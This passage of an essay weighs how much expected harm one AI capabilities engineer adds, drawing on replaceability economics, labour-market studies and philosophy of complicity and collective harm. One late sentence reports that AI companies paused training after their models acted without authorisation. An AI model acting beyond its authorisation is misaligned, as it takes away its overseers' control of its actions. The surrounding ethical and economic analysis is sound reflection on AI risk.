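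Other philosophers doubt that such a duty should depend on one person's expected harm. In *Climate Harms* (2019), Garrett Cullity questions that argument for offsetting and finds a stronger one based on the harm emitters do collectively. In *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* (2024), Placani imagines ten strangers on an underground train who discover that the straps they hold are slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. Each adds too little weight to notice, but Placani thinks each should let go if they can, and that emitters should likewise cut whatever emissions they can reasonably avoid. This would hold even if the expected harm of a Sunday drive were zero. But belonging to the group doesn't by itself make a yearly long-haul flight worse than a Sunday drive, so to compare them we still need an estimate of the harm each tonne does.

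## How much risk does one ML engineer add?

Economists have data for estimating the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, though their estimates vary widely. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a year of work on AI. We can still make some assumptions about the example engineer, who does capabilities work in machine learning (ML), and find out which of them the answer depends on.

The simplest measure is the average harm, which came to 80,000 expected deaths for each of the 10,000 engineers. But if one engineer quits, the other 9,999 will presumably build the same systems slightly later. A second calculation therefore estimates how long the delay is and how much good it does.

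Suppose that 1% fewer researchers would make progress 0.4% slower. Suppose also that a year's delay would cut the risk by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, because people would have longer to prepare. Then:

1. One engineer is 0.01% of the workforce, so without them progress is 0.4 × 0.01% = 0.004% slower.
2. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a year of the engineer's work brings dangerous AI closer by 525,600 × 0.00004 = 21 minutes.
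3. A year's delay would prevent 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths, so those 21 minutes add 80 million × 0.00004 = 3,200.

Both results are gross expected harm, because neither allows for someone else taking the engineer's job.

The first figure, an average, is 25 times the second, mostly because it divides up the risk from the whole project, while the second counts a single year's work. If the project takes ten years and the engineer stays throughout, the second method gives 32,000 deaths.

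The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the 0.4. If that figure holds for teams of any size, a lone engineer would make progress at 2.5% of the speed of all 10,000 together, but the last to join adds only 0.004%. The average contribution is 0.01%. As with chickens, the effect of one more contribution depends on how many other people contribute, and an engineer who decides whether to quit knows that thousands of others will probably stay. The second method is therefore the better guide to that decision. The average is closer to what each engineer would prevent if they all stopped permanently.

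### When would a delay cost more lives than it saves?

So far, delay has done nothing but good. But advanced AI might also cure diseases, and some people will die waiting for the cures. If a year's delay costs L lives in this way, the engineer's year of work adds

0.00004 × (80 million − L)

expected deaths. If L is more than 80 million, the sign flips and the engineer saves lives on balance by speeding things up.

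About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, L would be only about 60 million, and the engineer would still add 800 expected deaths. On these assumptions, medical progress alone can't justify the hurry.

The sign flips much more easily if delay reduces the risk less or if the catastrophe would kill fewer people. If a year's delay cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, the break-even point falls to 20 million lives, or about a third of all deaths. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, and a year's delay still cuts its probability by a full point, the break-even point is 8 million. But people who care about future generations would accept far more deaths from delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

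*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth from AI. It also notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, have mentioned risks of about 10–25% in interviews but continue to develop AI. Their position can be consistent, since someone can think the risk is 20% and also think that waiting would hardly reduce it.

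### Does faster progress make a catastrophe more likely?

In the 2023 round of the largest survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If all of that risk were a risk of extinction, the example engineer's average share would be 40,000 deaths using the median and about 130,000 using the mean. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers, and someone who trusted every respondent equally should use the mean.

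*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another result from the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The assumed 10% is therefore neither a fringe view nor a consensus.

It isn't clear how much to trust these answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

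The second calculation depends less on the size of the risk than on how much the risk changes when AI arrives later. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely no matter how long people have to prepare should conclude that making AI arrive 21 minutes sooner adds no risk.

The best evidence on this comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which collected forecasts from a panel of experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans by then. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

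The difference is eight percentage points. If the slow world would take eight years to catch up with the fast one, each year accounts for one point, as assumed above. If it would take 30 years, each year accounts for about a quarter of a point, and the engineer's 3,200 deaths fall to about 850.

Even that conversion gives the assumption more support than the forecasts justify. The experts compared two possible worlds and did not predict what a deliberate delay would achieve. For example, AI might progress slowly because it is hard to build, and the same difficulty might make it less dangerous. Their catastrophe also would not have to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The forecasts are much stronger evidence that speed is dangerous than they are for any particular number of deaths.

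### How much does one researcher speed up progress?

Losing 1% of researchers might slow progress by less than 1% for two reasons. Progress depends partly on computing power, since a company needs chips to test its ideas. Researchers also duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes".

A simple formula combines the two. Let L now stand for the amount of research labour and K for computing power. The speed of progress is proportional to

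(L^γ × K^(1−γ))^λ

where γ measures how much labour matters compared with computing, and λ is below one if researchers duplicate work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses λ in this way. Losing 1% of researchers then slows progress by about γ × λ percent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a γ of 0.7, because about 70% of American spending on research and development pays for labour. To get 0.4 from that, λ would have to be about 0.57. But AI companies need so much computing power that 0.7 is probably too high for them.

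EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports more direct evidence, from a survey that asked OpenAI researchers a hypothetical question. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their AI coding agents. If those losses are equally bad, then 0.7^(1−γ) = 0.6^γ, which makes γ about 0.41. That matches the assumed 0.4 only if nobody duplicates anybody's work. If λ is 0.5, so that doubling both staff and chips speeds up progress by just 41%, the engineer's year is worth about 11 minutes and 1,600 deaths. The researchers' answers are guesses, but they suggest that 0.4 is towards the high end.

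Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily people and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. In their simpler model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6% more computing per employee, which implies that the two are good substitutes. Their other model accounts for useful experiments becoming more expensive as the best AI models grow. The figure in that model was about zero, which implies that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

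Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right. They had only 27 data points, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

The difference between the models matters less for one engineer than it seems. If a company divides its budget sensibly between staff and chips, losing a small share of its staff slows its progress in proportion to labour's share of that budget, unless staff and chips can't replace each other at all. The difference matters far more if thousands of engineers quit together. Chips could make up for much of the loss if they are good substitutes for staff, but otherwise the engineers' departure would slow progress by much more than the number who left times the effect of one leaving.

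None of these figures includes a person's influence on other people. The designer Andy Matuschak had ideas for reading software built on language models and worried about speeding up AI. Someone told him that he was "just not that important" and that any acceleration he caused would be imperceptible. Matuschak (2023) replies in *Ethics of AI-based invention* that young designers copy his work, startups turn it into products, and both attract investment into AI. He accepts that his direct effect is tiny but thinks the indirect effects add up to more than he had assumed. A well-known researcher who publishes a new training method might likewise speed up AI by much more than 21 minutes.

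### Do AI agents shrink one person's part?

AI agents now do some of the research alongside engineers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent work for every workday of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The ratio is probably higher now, since Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds very rapid growth in researchers' use of agents. If a day of an agent's work contributed as much as a day of a person's, people would supply 1/4.1 = 24% of the labour, and the engineer's 21 minutes would shrink to about five.

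But this assumes that the agents would keep working without the engineer. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the engineer's agents stop when the engineer leaves, the project loses 4.1 out of every 41,000 workdays, which is the same share as before, one in 10,000.

EconoTimes reports that in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, though OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Agents' success also varies widely between tasks. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An engineer who monitors training runs is becoming easier to do without than one who writes that code.

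OpenAI expects the tasks that agents do worst to become the bottlenecks. Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, and agents learn to do 80 of them almost instantly. An engineer's day off would have made the project take 1% longer before, but now makes it take 5% longer. Automation has made that day of human work more important. It would become unimportant only once agents could do the other 20 days of work too.

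There is also a feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so an engineer who makes AI more efficient adds to the labour that will find the next improvement, which adds more labour still. This does not necessarily mean that one small contribution grows into a large one.

The effect snowballs if we measure how capable AI is on a given date, but not if we measure the delay. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is. A project that falls 21 minutes behind will reach every later stage 21 minutes late, however fast AI is improving by then. If progress speeds up for some outside reason, such as a growing supply of chips, the delay shrinks because the project makes up the lost progress at the higher speed. The second calculation measures harm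 by the delay, so we have no reason to multiply the 3,200 to account for the feedback loop.

### Is work at an AI company harmful overall?

An engineer can accept all this arithmetic and still think that the company makes the world safer. In a 2023 review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Arden Koehler and the team at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advised readers that some roles might be among the best ways to reduce the risk from AI, while others might be "extremely harmful". They revised the review in 2024 because events had made them more concerned about such jobs, though their overall view was still that "it's complicated".

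According to Koehler, the vast majority of roles at these companies probably speed up AI, including many outside research and engineering. The 2023 version guessed that advancing AI capabilities in general was probably harmful, because it leaves less time to prepare, but it also gave reasons to doubt this:

- The line between safety and capabilities research is blurred, and people have been bad at predicting which work will help with safety.
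- A careful company that stays ahead may keep less careful ones from taking the lead.
- Chips keep improving in the meantime, so if dangerous AI arrives later, it may then advance more suddenly.

The review was stricter about some jobs. It advised people not to work on making very large models more efficient to train unless they felt extremely positive about the company. An engineer who makes training 1% cheaper is doing that kind of work.

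80,000 Hours also asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and published the answers in *Anonymous advice*. Only 11 replied, and the organisation had chosen people it knew held a range of views, so the answers are useful for their arguments, but we can't infer from them what most experts think.

Some critics argue that nobody should take a job at these companies, even in safety. They point out that safety research often improves the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models behave better, and it turned out to be a breakthrough for commercial chatbots. Companies can also use tests for dangerous capabilities to improve those capabilities. A respected safety team may reassure governments and the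 public while the company keeps building systems that nobody knows how to control. And employees may gradually adopt their colleagues' views.

The strength of this case depends on how much risk a safety researcher removes. Suppose a researcher speeds up AI half as much as the example engineer does, adding 1,600 expected deaths a year. To do more good than harm, the researcher must reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than one in five million each year. That seems achievable for someone who finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour, but much less so for someone whose work mainly makes the product more pleasant to use. The critics are right that a job in safety isn't automatically beneficial, but they haven't shown that every such job is harmful.

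The case for staying is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and concerned employees can influence colleagues or warn the public. Coxon's warning, for instance, carried weight because he had worked at two of the companies. Insiders might also make it easier for a company to pause. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved its safeguards. If that delayed dangerous AI by one day, it offset a year's work by about 70 engineers like the one in the example.

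It may have achieved less than that. In the week after OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra model in August, chip use for that class of model fell by 59%. But researchers used more chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

Some leaders of these companies think the pace is too fast. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At about the same time, OpenAI published details of how AI was speeding up its research. It argued that automated researchers could help make AI safe, but admitted that it couldn't assume safety work would keep up.

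These arguments favour some employees more than others. Someone who builds safeguards or has real influence over whether to pause can plausibly claim to reduce the risk. An engineer who only makes training more efficient can claim this only if the company is so much safer than its rivals that helping it move faster reduces the risk. That might be true, but it needs evidence about that company. The forecasts and most of the other evidence suggest that speed itself adds to the danger.

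### How does the engineer compare with a voter and an emitter?

The engineer's threshold is harder to locate than a voter's, and crossing it may not be bad. An engineer's work is also less certain to do harm than carbon emissions are. Extra carbon looked beneficial only under Bressler's low estimate, whereas people who know the AI industry well disagree about whether a given job there does good or harm.

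Engineers' contributions are probably also less equal than those of voters or emitters. Each ballot in a district has the same effect, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. But one researcher may have an idea that saves a company months, while another spends a year on a method that doesn't work. Researchers' resources are unequal too. In October, for example, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

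Voters and drivers mostly act separately, whereas an engineer joins a company that pays for and coordinates its employees' work and can replace anyone who leaves.

| | Engineer | Voter | Emitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Unknown, and crossing some thresholds might lower the risk | One, which everybody knows | Probably millions, all unknown |
| Evenness of shares | Very uneven, because some ideas matter far more than others | Equal within a district, but not between districts | Equal per tonne, but not per person |
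| Replacement | Often likely, since the company can hire someone else | None, since nobody else can cast the ballot | Partial, since others may burn some of the fuel saved |
| Certainty about the sign | Low for many jobs, higher for work that only speeds up AI | Depends on how sure the voter is about the candidates | High |
| Membership of an organised group | Yes, as an employee | Loose at most, through a party | Usually none |

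## Does it excuse an engineer that someone else would do the work?

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health rules out many jobs, and the strain of relying on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older chemist tells him that the laboratory won't close if he refuses. The post will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

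In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams used this case to attack the view that only results matter. On that view, George should clearly take the post. Williams expected many readers to wonder whether that could be right, because the view leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do rather than what others do.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, expressed a similar thought when he left Google in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he was worried people would misuse AI, but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

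This is the excuse of pre-emption. Venkatesh argues that the appeal to thresholds, which helped to answer the person buying a chicken, doesn't work here. The laboratory is certain to fill the post whether or not George takes it, so the expected difference he makes is zero, however much harm the job does.

Small changes to the story alter this result. Let q be the probability that someone else does the job, and r the harm that person would do as a multiple of George's. Then

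expected marginal harm = gross expected harm × (1 − q × r)

In Venkatesh's version, q (the chance that someone else takes the job) and r (the harm that person would do relative to George) are both 1. In Williams's original, r is above 1 because the rival is keener, so George *prevents* harm by joining. If the other chemists might refuse as well, q falls below 1 and George may add some harm. Venkatesh suggests in a footnote that these possibilities, together with George's need for a salary, might cancel out. They might, but only by coincidence. Leaving the salary aside, if the chance of a replacement is 80%, the replacement would have to do exactly 25% more harm than George.

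### How often does someone else really do it?

In its early days, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically near zero, because someone else would otherwise do it. It used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology for that view. It points out that an employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary. Even if the employer finds someone, the person who gets the first offer is usually the best candidate, and the next one may be much worse. The replacement also has to give up whatever they would otherwise have done.

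Suppose that, if the example engineer refused, other people would do 95% of the same work. The engineer's 3,200 expected deaths a year then shrink to 3,200 × 0.05 = 160. The 95%, which we can call the displacement, is an assumption, and the result changes a lot with it:

| Displacement | Expected deaths the engineer adds per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,200 |
| 20% | 2,560 |
| 50% | 1,600 |
| 80% | 640 |
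| 95% | 160 |
| 99% | 32 |

Even if someone else would do 95% of the engineer's work, the remaining harm isn't negligible, because nobody would let a lorry driver go on adding 160 expected deaths a year. 95% is also a high figure to assume. If the company takes more than 18 days to find a replacement, it loses 5% of the year's work, even if the new person is just as good from the first day.

The effect of refusing also depends on where the replacement comes from. If the company hires someone from a rival lab, the rival now has a vacancy, which it may fill from a university. The chain ends when a post stays empty or goes to someone who wouldn't otherwise have done capabilities work. If that person leaves a job in AI safety to take the post, the engineer's refusal could do more harm than good.

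Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, applies economists' standard model of supply and demand. When one person withdraws from a labour market, wages rise slightly. This attracts some other workers, but it also leads employers to cut some posts. In this model, total employment falls by

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

of a job, where e_s measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to wages and e_d how strongly employers' demand does. If the two are equal, the market loses half a job. For it to lose only 5% of one, supply must be 19 times as responsive as demand. That is hard to believe of people who can improve the most advanced AI models, since few others could quickly learn to do the same. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours commented on Kuhn's post that one more person seeking a job typically adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, which implies a displacement of 20% to 80%.

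Kuhn adds that some firms have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who is good enough. If an AI company works this way, an engineer who turns it down leaves it with one fewer employee. A commenter replied that when good people leave a field, even these firms gradually accept slightly weaker candidates. That seems right over several years, but an engineer who thinks dangerous AI is close can't count on having that long.

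### What happens when a worker disappears?

The most direct evidence on whether someone else would do the work comes from firms where a worker died unexpectedly. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) compared about 34,000 small German firms where this had happened with similar firms where it hadn't. In the first year after the death, the firms hired an average of 0.40 more people than the comparison firms but still employed 0.34 fewer. In the second year they employed 0.12 fewer, and after that the gap was too small to detect.

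The shortfall adds up to about half a year of one person's work. For someone who would otherwise have stayed for five years, that is roughly a tenth of the work they would have done, so displacement within the firm was about 90%. This estimate is the best support for the engineer's excuse, but it measures the number of workers, not their output. It also leaves out any shortfall at the firms the new workers came from.

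Jäger and colleagues also estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. In his own part of the research, Nathan Lazarus estimates that the cost was almost three times higher where few people in the area could do the job. The firms had 14 employees on average, and half of them were in manufacturing. A lab that loses someone who knows how to train a very large model is presumably in a worse position than a workshop that loses a machinist.

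Economists can use visa lotteries to study the opposite case, in which a firm gains a worker. H-1B visas let American firms hire skilled foreigners. In some years, firms applied for more of these visas than the law allowed, and the government chose among the applications at random. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, found that a firm that won one more visa ended up with about 1.5 fewer *other* workers, which, taken literally, is a displacement of 150%.

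According to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025), a later study of another year's lottery by Mahajan and colleagues found that each win added 0.29 college-educated foreign-born workers to a firm and caused no overall job losses among native-born workers. Winning firms were also slightly more likely to survive. These findings may differ from those of Doran and colleagues because of the samples. Doran and colleagues studied about 2,750 employers, which were larger than most visa users and had usually secured other visas that year, while the later study covered about 20,000.

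The economists David Card and Giovanni Peri, quoted by the Mercatus Center, expect strong displacement where the number of positions is fixed, as at top universities. AI companies could be similar if a shortage of chips limits how many researchers they can usefully employ. If they are short of talent instead, displacement will be lower. None of these studies covered an AI lab, so they can't establish the true figure, but they suggest that 95% is generous to the engineer, particularly one with rare skills.

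Scientists can also replace each other without applying for the same job, by making the same discovery a little later. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), two and a half years after leaving Google, Hinton says that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two", because many others were working on similar ideas, and that he therefore doesn't feel very guilty.

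If a year's delay prevents 80 million expected deaths, as in the example engineer's case, then even a one-week delay prevents about 1.5 million, and a two-week delay about three million. It would be very unfair to apply this calculation to Hinton, because people would hardly have used an extra two weeks decades ago to prepare for a danger they weren't thinking about. It is more relevant to someone who speeds up AI by a week today.

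Hinton has a better excuse than that someone else would have done the work. He told Zhao that guilty regret is for people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, whereas he had expected AI to be mainly good and wasn't very aware of the risks. This affects how much he is to blame even if his work made a large difference. Engineers who now put the risk of extinction at 10% can't claim that they weren't aware of it.

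### Could everyone be right to carry on?

Suppose someone else really would do all the same work if the engineer refused. Jonathan Glover accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thought people often overlook an act's side effects. He was also uneasy about publicising the principle. According to notes from Pomona College, the worry is that people would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that they were making no difference, so it might be better if only a few people knew about it.

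A refusal may have the side effect of setting an example. Williams thought this would hardly matter in George's case, because his decision is private and his colleagues have probably made up their minds. Coxon's resignation was far more public, and its effect on other researchers could outweigh the work he stopped doing.

Many people would say that the excuse fails even without side effects. 80,000 Hours gives the example that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Under most moral theories that aren't purely about results, this is wrong, and under some, people are responsible simply for taking part in a wrong (complicity). But consequentialists face a difficulty, because on their view a group can produce a terrible result while every member acts rightly.

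Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, illustrates this with two factories on a river. Ann owns one and Ben the other, and each employs 100 people. Another 100 people live by fishing downstream. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish. Producing cleanly costs more, so a factory that does it alone goes out of business. The number of people who keep their livelihoods is then:

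| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

Ann and Ben, the two owners, would each pollute even if the other didn't, and each knows this about the other. If Ann alone produced cleanly, her workers would lose their jobs and no fish would be saved. A consequentialist therefore has to say that she is right to pollute, and the same goes for Ben. On this view, nobody has done anything wrong, even though the fishing community is ruined.

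Such cases are realistic. Pinkert describes arms dealers who sell to a rich warlord with an army of child soldiers. The warlord wants a certain number of guns and can afford to pay more for them, so each dealer knows that another will supply any guns he refuses to sell.

One response, which Pinkert traces to Betsy Postow and Derek Parfit, is that Ann and Ben act wrongly *together*, though neither acts wrongly alone. Pinkert objects that this is unfair if Ann would gladly produce cleanly as soon as Ben did. She has to pollute for her workers' sake, and the pair does wrong only because Ben won't produce cleanly.

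Pinkert therefore holds that people ought to act for the best as things are, and also be disposed to act for the best if others behaved differently. Stubborn Ann fails this second requirement and cooperative Ann meets it, although they put the same waste into the river. Pinkert calls this finding fault with a person's character, and avoids calling it blame. George could take the post and still meet the second requirement, provided he would give it up if his rival would too. An engineer who keeps working only because others do could also meet it, but one who would carry on even if everyone else stopped could not.

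Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of person someone is. Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. That suggests many of them would accept a general slowdown. But signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job, so we can't infer from the signatures how many would stop.

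Ann's excuse also depends on how sure she is that Ben will pollute. Suppose that they must decide at the same time and she thinks there is a probability p that he will produce cleanly. If she produces cleanly, she can expect 100 + 200p people to keep their livelihoods, against 200 − 100p if she pollutes. Producing cleanly is better whenever p is more than a third, so she may have to do it even if she thinks Ben will probably pollute.

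Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, reject Pinkert's solution because its two requirements can conflict. Killing one child to save nineteen might be the best thing to do as things stand, but it might also harden the killer so much that he would behave badly afterwards. The example is extreme, but they think smaller conflicts would be common, since time spent improving one's character can't be spent doing good.

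They also ask how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. If Ann's stubbornness is harmless only because Ben is already stubborn, and Ben's only because Ann is, neither could have been the first. Somebody must have made a choice when a better outcome was possible, and ordinary consequentialism can condemn that choice. The same question is worth asking about a real race, because a company that now says it can't stop alone may have helped create that situation.

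Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, studied a larger version of the problem in the clothing industry. In Venkatesh's summary, small manufacturers overwork and underpay their staff because exporters press them on price, and multinational brands put pressure on the exporters. A manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher one, and a brand that paid more would lose out to its competitors. Each can truthfully say that the same harm would happen without it.

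Young calls this structural injustice. She is reluctant to blame people for acts that made no difference, but she thinks they are obliged to work with others to change the conditions that make individual restraint pointless. An engineer could accept the whole replacement argument and still have this duty. The engineer also usually has more freedom to act than a garment manufacturer who depends on each new order, since someone with such rare skills can probably find other well-paid work.

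### What if a less responsible company would build it?

AI companies have their own version of the excuse, in which the replacement is worse. As Coxon and Marks both described it, the company keeps going because it fears that less responsible competitors will build the technology first. In this version, r in the formula for George is above 1, so stopping would do harm.

Suppose a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race and its rival has a 15% chance. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 15%. If it stays and is equally likely to win or lose, the risk is ½ × 5% + ½ × 15% = 10%, plus whatever the race adds by making both companies hurry. Staying is therefore better if the race adds less than five percentage points. If the careful company is only two points safer than its rival, the race must add less than one point for staying to be better. A more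 responsible company therefore reduces the risk by staying only if it is safer by a wide enough margin, and likely enough to win, to make up for the extra haste.

If employees of four companies each think their own is the most responsible, at least three of the four groups are wrong. People tend to join companies they trust and leave when they stop trusting them, so we would expect employees to be confident in their company whether or not it deserved it. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that the company is more responsible than its rivals. If an engineer allows for this and concludes that their company is as likely to be ten points more dangerous than its rival as ten points safer, the two possibilities cancel, leaving only the danger added by the race.

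Hinton's account of how the race began also counts against the excuse. He told Zhao that Google had built good chatbots before anyone else but did not release them, partly to avoid interfering with its search business. He told Ben Lazarus that after OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft, Google had "no choice" but to release its own. If he is right, Google could use the excuse at that point, but OpenAI could not, because its main competitor had been holding back.

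Still, one of the companies may be right that it is more careful than the others. They are run by different people with different habits, so they are unlikely to be equally careful. Hinton, who no longer works for any of them, calls Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg irresponsible but thinks the other leaders know the risks and would like to reduce them. Even Coxon, who left Anthropic in protest, had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. A much safer company could use a lead to test its models for longer, and might do a lot of good by continuing to compete. The most convincing evidence that a company is safer would be decisions that hurt it commercially, such as holding back a finished model while a rival released one.

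Pinkert's requirement also applies to companies. If its rivals would stop too, a company has no reason to build dangerous AI for fear that a worse rival would build it instead. A company that relies on this excuse should therefore be ready to stop with them. The evidence that companies are ready to do this is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each took steps to pause training after their models acted without authorisation. But both were also said to be working on more powerful models, and OpenAI began training one of these on 28 August.

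Even if a careful company has a good argument that its work keeps a worse rival from winning, that argument may do little to excuse an engineer who works there. If other people would do 95% of the engineer's work anyway, they would also provide 95% of the help it gives the company. An engineer who discounts their share of the harm because they are replaceable must therefore discount their share of the benefit too.

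The exception is someone whose replacement would make worse decisions. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* once argued that a banker who cares about ethics is more likely than the next candidate to do the right thing when the job leaves them free to choose. The organisation later became more cautious. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (MacAskill 2017) concludes that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a career that directly causes significant harm, even if it seems to do more good overall. The banking argument has some force for a manager who can delay a release, but much less for an engineer whose job is to make training 1% cheaper, because a more scrupulous engineer would make it cheaper in the same way.

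## Can people be to blame for a harm their own act did not change?

Suppose an AI company causes a catastrophe, and one of its engineers was so easy to replace that the catastrophe would have happened in exactly the same way without them. Many people would still think this engineer bears more moral responsibility for it than someone who never worked there. Several philosophers have tried to explain why without claiming that the engineer made a difference.

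### The bombers of Dresden

In February 1945, about 8,000 Allied airmen bombed the German city of Dresden and started a firestorm. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) describes every one of them as implicated in the firestorm, although he assumes so many planes took part that no ordinary airman changed the result. He also considers the raids indefensible, which is controversial. Each airman could truthfully tell a survivor that the city would have burned without him. Kutz answers that the airmen burned it together, and that each meant to do his part.

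Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the principle behind this answer: if I intentionally take part in a wrong or a harm, I am accountable for what we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". Taking part in this sense requires what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, breaks this down into two conditions. The members must have roughly the same goal in mind, and each must voluntarily do something meant to contribute to it. They don't have to like the goal. An airman who hated the raid but flew because he feared a dishonourable discharge meets both conditions.

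The airmen knew what the raid was for, but people in large organisations often say they know little about the wider plan. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Even if the engineer has doubts about the company's aims, Kutz holds him accountable because he keeps working with it. Kutz also describes Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory, where the Defense Department funds her research on technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the project the department is paying for.

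Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz argues that Miriam can't plausibly keep up this view of herself, but some people rationalise so well that they could keep it up for a whole career. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether the view fits the job. A basketball player can break a rule now and then, but can't reject the rules altogether and still be a basketball player. Similarly, if an organisation's aims define someone's job, that person can't coherently describe the job as unconnected with those aims, however sincerely they believe it.

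A pretraining engineer who says "I only make training cheaper" is in much the same position as Miriam, because the company wants cheaper training in order to build more powerful models. On Kutz's view, the engineer isn't excused even if somebody else would have taken the job and done all the same work, because the engineer still intended to do their part.

Relying on intention is a problem because a person can intend to take part and contribute nothing. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, accepts this and argues that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they succeed in contributing. Katz discusses a Nazi who posts propaganda online to help his fellow Nazis win recruits. The others despise him and ignore his posts, and he wins nobody over. Katz calls this attempted complicity, which seems right. The man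 is to blame for trying, but it would be odd to blame him for recruits he didn't help to win.

### Five people push a car

If blame for a harm requires some causal connection to it, we need a test of causation that an act can pass without making a difference. Suppose five people push a stuck car that any three of them could move. As with Goldman's unnecessary votes, no single push is needed, but each may still be a cause.

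Lawyers and philosophers often use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for such cases. Olle Torpman gives a precise version in Campbell and Torpman's collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024). An act contributes to an outcome if it belongs to a set of acts that is enough for the outcome, and no smaller part of that set would have been enough.

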